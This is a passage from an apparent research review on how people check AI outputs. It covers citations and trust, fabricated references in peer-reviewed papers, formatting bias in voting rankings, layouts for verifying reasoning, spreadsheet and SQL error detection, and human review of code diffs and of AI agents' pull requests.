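When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some of that confidence was justified, because the average includes people who read the sources and rejected the AI's answer.

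People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the two populations as 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so some of the difference in agreement may come from the questions.

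As in the skin diagnosis experiment, the form that gives the highest average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, sources alone would do best if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would do best if it were right more often.

### Trust in citations that support nothing

All the sources in Kim's experiment were real and relevant, so opening one could help a reader find a mistake. Ding and colleagues tested what happens when citations are useless. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions.

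Ding and colleagues found that average trust in answers was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a statistical model that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, citations added 0.39 points, but this fell by 0.27 if they were random. The net gain from random citations was only about 0.13 points, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that even random citations raise trust. Checking the links seemed to remove that gain, since people who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than answers without any.

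Votes on AI search tools provide stronger evidence that readers reward irrelevant citations. On the website Search Arena, people ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the one they prefer. Miroyan and colleagues analyzed about 12,000 votes and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For roughly 800 conversations, they also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association. These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have won because they were better in other ways.

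People who ask about scientific literature may be more discerning. Voters on *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for such questions, clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers preferred a wider range of sources but fewer citations. They also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, a fault readers can see without opening the sources. But *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that when two AI-written literature reviews differed greatly in their number of citations, that number almost decided the vote.

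### Invented references that passed peer review

Expert reviewers can miss fabricated references too. Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 references to articles that don't exist, in 2,810 peer-reviewed papers (University of Eastern Finland, *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*). In one paper, 18 of 30 references were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

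Invented references quickly became more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, but the audit could not determine the cause. Businesses that sell fake papers also produce invented references.

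These counts are probably far too low. The audit left out references without an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and did not estimate how many fakes it missed, as Practical Neurology notes. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a broader method, looking up the titles of 111 million references. They treated the share of titles that could not be found before language models became common as ordinary error. The excess over that rate implies about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers.

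One of the four was PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team used. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's team confirmed in three years. Zhao's method can't identify which references are fake, and some of the excess could have other causes.

They also measured how many invented references got past the people screening papers. On arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, an estimated 78.8% passed moderation, although moderators don't set out to audit reference lists. For papers first posted on bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, 85.3% of the invented references were still there when a journal published the paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 invented citations in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, each of which had three to five expert reviewers.

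Once published, an invented reference can mislead even readers who open their sources. Topaz told 林 that the rate was about 57% higher in review articles, which summarize earlier research and often inform medical guidelines. A doctor who follows a citation to a real review article may find the claim there, supported by a citation to a study that doesn't exist.

The latest AI models hardly ever invent references, according to a Stanford University study described in Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. But a real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for, and readers may be less inclined to open sources once they know the references are real.

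### Length, headings and bold type

Formatting also wins votes, though unlike a citation it gives readers no source to open. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 comparisons of answers from 116 models on Compar:IA, a French voting site. Considered separately, bold type, headings and lists were associated with advantages of 27.0%, 22.3% and 16.8%. These features often appear together, and when the analysis included all of them, along with emoji and code blocks, the advantages fell to 19.0%, 9.1% and 6.6%.

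Sites like these use the votes to rank AI models, so a model could move up the ranking by formatting its answers more heavily. Style control is a statistical correction for this. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and uses the difference to predict the vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

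P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γx))

The number x measures how much two answers, A and B, differ in a feature such as length, and γ is how strongly voters reward that feature. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) calculates the difference in length as A's length minus B's, divided by their combined length. Other features, such as headings, lists and bold type, each have their own x and γ.

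Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, which is a 100-point lead on the scale used by Arena, a widely used ranking site. A's answers are always 600 words long and B's are always 200, so x is (600 − 200)/800, or 0.5. If γ is 1, length contributes 0.5 to the exponent. A 64% win rate corresponds to a total exponent of about 0.576, which leaves only 0.076 for the difference in strength. If their answers were equally long, A would be expected to win about 52% of votes, and its lead would shrink to 13 points.

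Votes on these two models alone could not determine γ, because A's answers are always longer and its advantage could come from length or quality. The regression estimates γ from votes across many models, including cases where the stronger model gave the shorter answer.

Arena has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). On Compar:IA, correcting for style significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models. Length matters most of the features in Arena's correction. Its effect depends on the voters and the questions, with a coefficient of 0.33 on Search Arena and 0.14 on SciArena.

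Style control can also overcorrect. A longer answer may win because it includes something useful that the shorter one omits, and the regression can't fully separate that from a preference for length. The correction also doesn't help a reviewer judging a single answer, because it changes only the ranking.

### Would it look different if the claim were false?

A reviewer can tell a checkable feature from a decorative one by asking whether the feature would look different if the claim were false. Bold type would look the same, because an AI system can bold a wrong number as easily as a correct one.

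Suppose 80% of an AI system's claims are right, and it attaches citations to 95% of its right claims and 90% of its wrong ones. Seeing a citation should then raise a reader's estimate that a claim is right from 80% to only 80.9%. If the reader opens the source, and sources support 95% of right claims but only 5% of wrong ones, finding support should raise the estimate to 98.7%.

The table applies the test to the claim that Harrow's new term is 54 days, when the contract allows 45.

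| Feature | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| "54 days" in bold under a heading | The same as if the claim were true |
| A citation of clause 7.2, unopened | The same as if the claim were true |
| A citation of clause 7.2, opened | A contract that allows 45 days |
| Clause 7.2, copied by software next to the figure | A quotation that allows 45 days |
| Clause 7.2, quoted by the AI system from memory | Possibly a quotation that allows 54 days |

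A citation therefore passes the test only if the reviewer opens it. If software copies the clause into the table, the reviewer doesn't need to open the citation. A quotation that the AI system writes itself is less reliable, because the system may repeat its mistake there and show the reviewer two matching figures that are both wrong.

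## Tables, pseudo-code and diagrams: the same content in different layouts

When software copies clause 7.2 next to Harrow's figure, the reviewer can compare the two numbers without searching for either. Layout can make other checks easier. If a table has a cell for each value, any value the AI system omitted appears as a blank, whereas a paragraph without it reads normally. A diagram can link each result to the numbers behind it, so a reader can trace a wrong total back to the step that caused it. But a neat table can hide how the AI system arrived at its numbers.

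### One wrong step in three layouts

Suppose an office orders 6 boxes of paper at $24 each and 4 ink cartridges at $35 each. The shop takes 10% off paper, and delivery costs $15. An AI system works out the bill:

> Six boxes of paper at $24 come to $144 and four cartridges at $35 come to $140, which makes $284. The 10% discount takes off $28.40. Adding $15 for delivery gives a total of $270.60.

The correct total is $284.60, because the discount applies only to the paper and is worth $14.40. Here is the same solution as a table:

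| Item | Worked from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 6 × $24 | $144.00 |
| Ink | 4 × $35 | $140.00 |
| Goods | Paper + ink | $284.00 |
| Discount | 10% of goods | $28.40 |
| Total | Goods − discount + $15 delivery | $270.60 |

And here it is as pseudo-code, which looks like a computer program but is meant for people to read:

```
paper    = 6 * 24                  # 144.00
ink      = 4 * 35                  # 140.00
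goods    = paper + ink             # 284.00
discount = 0.10 * goods            # 28.40
total    = goods - discount + 15   # 270.60
```

A full check of the table or the pseudo-code takes 16 steps. The reader compares six numbers (6, 24, 4, 35, 10% and 15) with the order, redoes five calculations, and checks whether each of the five uses of an earlier result is correct. The AI system copied every number correctly, made no arithmetic mistakes, and used the right earlier result in four of the five cases, so 15 of the steps reveal no error. The reader finds the error only by comparing "10% of goods" with the order.

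The paragraph omits what the 10% applies to. To find out, the reader has to calculate 10% of $144, $140 and $284, which brings the count to 19. A reader in a hurry may notice that $28.40 is a tenth of $284 and move on.

A more careful paragraph would include the words "of the $284", but the paragraph format doesn't prompt the writer to add them. In a table, an empty cell under "Worked from" would make the omission obvious. A diagram would show the same link as an arrow from goods, instead of from paper, to the discount.

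### Students checking AI solutions to math problems

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested layouts like these on 125 students at two American universities. Each student checked ten solutions to school math problems, each four to seven steps long. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of deliberately inserted error. Students decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the step where it went wrong.

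The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. Plain text gave the problem, the steps and the answer. Interactive text showed the same explanation one step at a time. The pseudo-code format had a line for each step and tracked the value of each variable. The graph was a diagram with a node for each quantity and lines for the operations connecting them.

| Format | Correct judgments | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
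|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants were significantly better at making correct judgments and locating the wrong step with each of the three alternatives than with plain text. For judgments, the evidence was strongest for the graph (p = 0.003) and only just significant for interactive text (p = 0.047). The three did not differ significantly from each other in judgments, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

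The judgment scores are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The graph could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to keep the task short, since a balanced set with all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions. But each student therefore saw only one correct solution, which leaves about 31 judgments per format for estimating the false alarm rate.

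The scores do put limits on the detection rate. The plain text group caught 70.6% of the wrong solutions if every student approved the correct one, and 81.7% if every student rejected it. The same calculation for the graph group gives 84.0% to 95.1%, so that group caught a larger share of errors however its students judged the correct solution. The ranges for interactive text and pseudo-code overlap with the range for plain text.

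Locating the wrong step is better evidence of understanding, because a student can suspect an error without knowing which step is wrong. A student who picked a step at random would be right 14% to 25% of the time.

It is less clear that layout caused the improvement. The three alternative formats also put the problem beside the solution, summarized its key numbers, gave each quantity its own color and added playback buttons. Interactive text had all these features but kept the explanation in words. Switching from plain text to interactive text accounts for 7.1 of the 12.1 points between plain text and the graph in correct judgments, and 13.2 of the 19.1 points in locating the wrong step. Most of the benefit may therefore come from changes that an AI system could make to ordinary prose.

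The paper also mistakenly gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for the overall tests of whether the four groups differed in judgments, in locating the wrong step and in time. Three measures are very unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two are probably copying errors. The result for time is the least plausible, because the averages differ by less than 7 seconds while the standard deviations are around 40 seconds. The main findings don't depend on the repeated number, because the comparisons between pairs of formats have their own values for judgments and for locating the wrong step.

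The students could easily have solved these problems themselves, so the results may not apply to reviewers who are less sure of the subject. Diagrams also don't always help, since flowcharts of AI agents' actions performed poorly in other research.

### Why no layout suits every check

Researchers compared graphs with tables for years without settling when each works better. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed an explanation called cognitive fit. As TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory* summarizes, people solve problems more effectively when the way information is presented matches the task, because they don't have to convert the information in their heads first. A table suits someone looking for an exact value, and a graph suits someone looking for a trend or comparing overall patterns.

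Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, gave people a year of bank deposits and withdrawals as either a graph or a table. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces examples of both. A reader can get the exact deposit for June from the table, but has to estimate it from the height of a line on the graph. The graph makes it easier to see whether withdrawals were catching up with deposits, because the reader can check whether the two lines converge instead of comparing the numbers month by month.

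Checking an AI output involves both kinds of task. A table would be better for confirming that Harrow's term is 45 days, and a chart would be better for spotting one supplier among 500 whose term is ten times longer than the rest. The useful layout for the office order showed where the discount came from. A reviewer doesn't know in advance which type of error an output contains, so the theory gives a reason to offer more than one view of the same content.

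Zhou's experiment was too small to show whether different layouts suit different types of error. Each type received only about 31 judgments per format, and the difference between formats was not significant for any single type.

### What a finished spreadsheet hides

The table for the office order had a column explaining each amount. A spreadsheet normally displays only the amounts, so a cell showing $28.40 looks the same whether it contains a formula or a number someone typed in.

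Research on spreadsheets long predates AI-generated ones. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people looking for errors found about 60% of them on average. In one of the studies reviewed, people with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but didn't find more errors. Having a group check every cell works better but still catches only about 80% of errors, according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

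Even when reviewers catch 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet, its total can often still be wrong, because one bad cell can affect every calculation that depends on it. Panko reports that people typically make errors in 1% to 5% of the cells they fill in. If each of n cells has a chance e of being wrong, and any error changes the final total, the total is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With 100 cells and an error rate of 2%, that is 87%. If a reviewer then fixes 60% of the errors, the error rate falls to 0.8%, but the total is still wrong 55% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and an AI system's error rate may be quite different.

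*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) tested whether seeing the formulas helps reviewers find errors in a spreadsheet. 113 business students searched for eight seeded errors and found about half of them. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers. A paper layout with each formula printed under its value didn't help students find errors either, although it seemed to reduce false alarms. Students found more errors on paper than on a screen, but they also took longer, so the extra time may partly explain the difference.

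One possible reason formulas made no difference is that a formula shows how a cell gets its value but not whether the calculation is the right one. For example, "10% of goods" is a valid formula, and a reader has to know about the shop's discount to object to it.

Research on errors that nobody planted fits this explanation. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) asked students to check spreadsheets that other students had built. The checkers found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. They caught 69% of execution errors, where the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly, and 48% of planning errors, where the builder had the wrong idea. Planning errors, which made up 84% of the total, often leave nothing odd in the cell.

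Aurigemma and Panko also describe a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson that compared how well 65 people and 11 checking programs found 15 seeded errors. The people had an average of nearly seven years' spreadsheet experience. Detection rates varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Error | Found by people | Flagged by software |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers the wrong range of cells | 57% | 9% |
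| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |

A number stored as text looks like any other number on the screen, but a formula that adds up the column may skip it. Software can detect this from the cell's type. Two checking tools did far worse with errors that students had made naturally, usefully flagging an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities, even though the people running them knew where the errors were. The test did not include one tool's mapping features, which display a spreadsheet's structure.

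The gap between seeded and natural errors also matters for AI reviewers. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 seeded errors in a spreadsheet, while the weakest of 20 models found 4. Natural planning errors could be harder to find than these seeded ones.

People now also have to check spreadsheets that AI systems build. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) found that AI models were moderately good at changing individual cells but struggled to keep linked cells consistent. Its error categories include double counting and fixed numbers typed into formulas. For example, a formula with a 10% discount typed into it gives the right total until the shop changes its discount. After that, the total is wrong, but the spreadsheet shows no error.

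Viewing the formulas would reveal the embedded number, but *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) points out that it wouldn't show that the spreadsheet is accurate. Setting every input to 0 or 1 catches certain errors, but a full test requires examples with known answers. A new problem may have no such examples, and the only way to get them may be to build a second spreadsheet, in which case checking takes about as much work as building the first.

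### Checking AI data analyses and database queries

AI systems also answer questions about data, often by writing a short program or a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The user may then see only a number or a small table. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals check such analyses. The professionals could see an explanation, the code, the original data and tables of intermediate results.

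Most of the analyses contained real mistakes by an AI system. It missed products listed under "Nivea Men" when asked for the top five Nivea products, and it counted individual units instead of different products when asked how many items customers had returned. Other mistakes included filtering flights in the wrong order and calculating percentages in the wrong direction.

The analysts usually checked the AI system's procedure first and turned to the data once they noticed a problem. This order could let some errors through. For example, an analyst may accept a step that selects products whose brand is "Nivea" and never see that the data lists "Nivea Men" as a separate brand. Gu and colleagues set out to describe how people check, so their study doesn't report how often analysts caught errors.

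In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), 20 people who knew SQL each answered 12 questions about a database. Half wrote their own queries, and half used an AI system that wrote a query and displayed it for them to check or edit. The AI group took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the group without AI. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08). One person's AI system also kept timing out, and without that person the AI group's score was 50%.

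More than half of the wrong answers in the AI group (34 of 65) came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. The same was true of 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people working by hand, so errors that give no warning aren't unique to AI. They are also hard to catch in program code. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people fixed only 28 of 71 such errors.

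One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people with AI help submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The query was on the screen next to the result, and everyone in the study could read SQL. But 39 is a believable number, and a count doesn't show which names it includes.

Ipeirotis and Zheng did not record the AI system's original queries, so nobody can tell how many mistakes people corrected before submitting. They also couldn't separate the effect of seeing the query from the effect of the rest of the system.

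Several researchers have tried to make database queries easier to check. Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gave 26 people incorrect queries and asked them to repair as many as they could in 45 minutes. People fixed 55% of the queries by editing them directly, 56% with a step-by-step explanation, 60% with a diagram and 53% with a chatbot. The differences were not significant.

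This seems to conflict with Zhou's results, but the task was different. Participants were all repairing queries known to be wrong, so the experiment didn't test whether they could tell a wrong query from a correct one. They said the step-by-step explanation was more useful for finding errors than for fixing them, and half ranked it the most useful method.

Another tool, SQLucid, had better results. It uses highlighting to link each part of an explanation to the matching part of the query, and lets the user edit either one. In a study of 30 people that Ipeirotis and Zheng describe, users completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% with the step-by-step tool and 56% with the chatbot, both of which Ning's team had also tested. Ning's queries were harder, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Zhou's three successful formats also all used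 highlighting.

Another approach is to show the table after each step of the calculation. *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides a question into simple steps, runs each as a database command and highlights the cells it used. Computer science students who were shown these explanations correctly predicted the system's answer 93.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% when the explanation was a single SQL query.

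Predicting a system's answer is easier than judging whether it is correct, because a clear explanation of a wrong method also lets the reader predict the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested error detection only with AI judges. Three OpenAI models judged answers correctly 72% to 77% of the time with the intermediate tables, and 50% to 56% with a single query. But the system's answers to such questions were right about 78% or 83% of the time, depending on the model it used, so a judge that accepted every answer would probably have scored higher.

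### Wrong filters and missing rows

A table makes wrongly included rows easier to notice than wrongly omitted ones. A reader who saw Douglas Adams in a list of 39 authors could question whether he belonged there. When a filter removes too much, the remaining rows may all be correct. For example, a list of five Nivea products looks complete whether or not the AI system considered "Nivea Men".

| Error | What the finished table shows | What would expose it |
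|---|---|---|
| The filter for "Adam" also finds "Adams" | A plausible count | A list of the matching names |
| The filter for "Nivea" misses "Nivea Men" | Five products, as requested | A list of the brands that the filter excluded |
| The percentages use the wrong total | Plausible percentages | Row and column totals, which show what adds up to 100 |
| Someone typed a number in place of a formula | The same number that the formula would give | The formula, or a change to one of the inputs |
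| The program dropped some of the data | Results for the rest of the data | The number of rows before and after each step |

Some errors appear only when someone runs the program. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes AI reviewers examining statistical analyses. One reviewer found silently dropped observations, data loaded in reverse order, and mismatches between the reported results and the code's output. Finding such problems often required reading and running the code.

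A missing row can be hard to notice even in a short table. Suppose the AI system overlooks one of the twelve supplier contracts and produces a table with eleven rows. A reviewer could check each row against its contract, find every term correct and still not notice the omission, because it leaves no blank cell. If software first created a row for every contract in the folder and the AI system then filled in the terms, the overlooked supplier would appear with an empty cell beside its name.

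## Diffs: what reviewers catch in code changes

A diff shows every line the AI system changed, whether or not the system mentions it, so it guards against one kind of omission that a finished table can hide. But it shows little of the unchanged code, and a change that looks right by itself can fail when it interacts with that code.

### A bug in an unchanged line

Suppose the company from the earlier example pays its suppliers with a program that sends each payment 25 days after the invoice date. Under the old contracts, every supplier allowed 30 days. Now that the terms differ, the company asks an AI system to make the program pay each supplier on the last day its contract allows. The AI system submits this diff:

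```
  for invoice in unpaid:
-     pay_on = invoice.date + days(25)
+     pay_on = invoice.date + days(terms[invoice.supplier])
      if is_weekend(pay_on):
          pay_on = next_weekday(pay_on)
```

The reviewer starts with the purpose, which is to pay as late as possible without missing a deadline. The changed line replaces 25 days with the number of days in the supplier's contract, as the company asked. A reviewer who read only the two marked lines would approve the change.

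Next, the reviewer works out what the unchanged lines do with the new date. These lines move any payment that falls on a weekend to the next weekday. The reviewer can then compare the program's behavior with its purpose using an example. Harrow allows 45 days for payment, so if it sends an invoice on Wednesday, July 1, 2026, payment is due on Saturday, August 15. The program pays on Monday, August 17, two days late.

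The weekend rule caused no late payments before, because moving a payment from day 25 to day 27 left three days to spare. With the new line, about two payments in seven would be late. The AI system should have changed the weekend rule too.

In this diff, the rule sits right below the change. Diffs usually display only about three unchanged lines on either side, so if the rule came ten lines later, the reviewer would have to open the whole file to see it. Other errors don't appear in the diff. If the list of terms still has 54 days for Harrow, the program will pay nine days late, and the diff will look the same. If a new supplier is missing from the list, the program may crash, but nothing in the diff shows where a check for missing suppliers should be. If another program forecasts the company's cash on the assumption that payments leave after 25 days, its forecasts will now be wrong, although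 none of its own lines changed.

A reviewer may also lack a rule to check against. For example, everyone in the finance department may know that the bank takes a day to process payments, but nobody has written it down. A programmer from another department reviewing the code would have no reason to object to a payment being sent on the day it is due.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Zietsman (2026) tested whether AI reviewers find bugs that break conventions not stated in the code. Each of three small experiments used five Python functions with one planted bug apiece, and AI models reviewed every function five times. Zietsman also wrote executable scenarios, which are examples of correct behavior that a computer can run. One scenario requires that a ten-item list with five items per page have items 6 to 10 on its last page.

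The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude found all of them every time. The bugs in the second broke conventions from fields such as insurance and finance. In a trial run, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with the comments. After Zietsman replaced those comments with neutral descriptions, Claude still found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four of five reviews. It never found the fifth, a function that estimated interest rates with a different formula from the one bond markets use. In all five reviews, it raised an irrelevant concern about sorting and declared the function correct.

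The third experiment compared four AI tools. The table gives the number of reviews, out of five, in which each tool found the bug.

| What the function handles | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
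| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Overall, the tools found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. The fuel function swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft, requiring 45 minutes for jets instead of 30. Claude's reviews all gave the swapped figures as the official rule. Small hints also affected detection. Amazon Q found the gas bug in all five reviews when an unused line of code pointed to the answer, but in two after Zietsman removed that line.

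The executable scenarios caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman wrote them to target those bugs, so they show only that a computer can enforce a convention once someone has written it down, not that a team would have thought to do so. The reviewers were all AI models, and a person who worked in aviation might have spotted the fuel error at once. Reviewers without that knowledge might be able to check for the error if a one-line comment stated the convention.

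### What people find when they read code

Reading code can be an effective way to find bugs. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Basili and Selby asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for faults in small programs, either by reading the code or by testing it in one of two ways. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. However, they read complete programs, not diffs.

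Diffs become harder to check as they grow. For a 2019 experiment with 50 people, mostly professional developers, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli planted defects in one small and two larger code changes. Reviewers found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. People with more working memory were better at finding defects that involved several separate pieces of code, such as a payment date that conflicts with a weekend rule, but working memory made almost no difference for other defects.

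The order of the files can matter too. In *First Come First Served*, a 2022 study, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues had 106 people review a change with two defects in different files, and swapped the positions of the files for half of them. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. Popular review tools list files alphabetically, so a reviewer's chance of catching a bug may depend partly on the file's name.

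Reviewers also miss security flaws they can recognize when they aren't looking for them. Another 2022 experiment, *Less Is More* by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, gave 150 people the same code change, which contained a vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, while adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement.

AI review comments also draw reviewers to particular parts of the code, which can distract them from the rest. In a 2025 experiment by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review as a starting point. Those who had the AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned. They reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

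Adding AI output to a diff can also give reviewers more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool, tested at Meta in late 2024, that drafts patches to address reviewers' comments. The tool was meant to save time for the programmer who wrote the code, but reviewers could also see the patches and felt responsible for checking them. Total time in review rose by 3.0%, which could be chance (p = 0.095). When Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only on request, the slowdown disappeared. The experiment did not measure how many bugs people found.

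### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Programmers usually submit a code change as a pull request, which includes a written description and lets other people review the change before merging it. AI agents now open pull requests themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the reviews on 33,596 of these agent-opened pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

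| Who left a review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only AI agents | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| AI agents and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People left a review on 5,350 of the pull requests, or 15.9%. (The paper's text puts mixed reviews at 40.34% of the pull requests that had any review, but its own counts give 31.09%.)

A project's maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so a missing review doesn't prove that nobody looked. A recorded review is also weak evidence that somebody read the code, because Duma and colleagues count comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

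AI authorship may not be the main reason for the low rate of human review. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. However, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 1.6% on people's.

Human review of agents' work may also have become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied only merged pull requests and found that the share of agents' pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But they warn that such results depend on whether a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.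 That choice determines whether agents' pull requests appear to get more or less independent review than people's.

At one software company, human reviewers checked and commented on a smaller share of code changes as the number of changes grew. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at the company, which had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half of all pull requests. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

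A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully for an hour or only glanced at it, and the records don't show which. This is one reason people have proposed auditing whether reviewers understand what they approve. The typical reviewer at this company wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout but roughly doubled their silent approvals, so most of the additional reviews were the kind that leaves the least evidence.

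### Bugs after the merge

If weaker review let more AI-written bugs through, programmers should have had more bugs to fix later. He et al. checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after pull requests the company had labeled as AI-authored.

But people who use AI heavily may open more pull requests of every kind. To check for this, He and colleagues used new features as a placebo, since buggy code shouldn't cause a programmer to add features. New features were also 4.8 points more common after AI-authored pull requests, and the two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.78). The apparent rise in fixes therefore seems to reflect more pull requests overall rather than more bugs in AI-authored code.

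The measure is rough. A bug fix followed 45.5% of pull requests within a week, and many of those fixes were probably unrelated to the earlier change. He and his colleagues had no data on which files each fix touched, and they could not count bugs that nobody had fixed or that somebody else fixed. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared how often merged pull requests from agents and from people introduced bugs, using 2,275 of each from Python projects. For each later bug fix, software found which earlier change had last touched the lines the fix altered. Agents' pull requests were linked to bugs slightly less often than people's in all four periods, but the difference was negligible in size and statistically significant in only one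 period.

This method also has trouble with omissions. A fix that only adds a missing check changes no existing line, so there is nothing to trace back. The comparison also covered only merged changes, which excludes any bad ones that reviewers rejected, and agents tended to get repetitive, well-defined tasks. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that agents' merged code is much buggier than people's, but it doesn't show how much reviewers contributed to that result.

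### When the description and the diff disagree

A pull request contains the diff and a prose description of the change, which the AI system often writes. For the payment program, the description might read "Pays every supplier on the last day its contract allows and handles weekends correctly." Someone who reads that first may take the weekend rule in the diff as confirmation that the AI system considered weekends, even though the rule is the bug.

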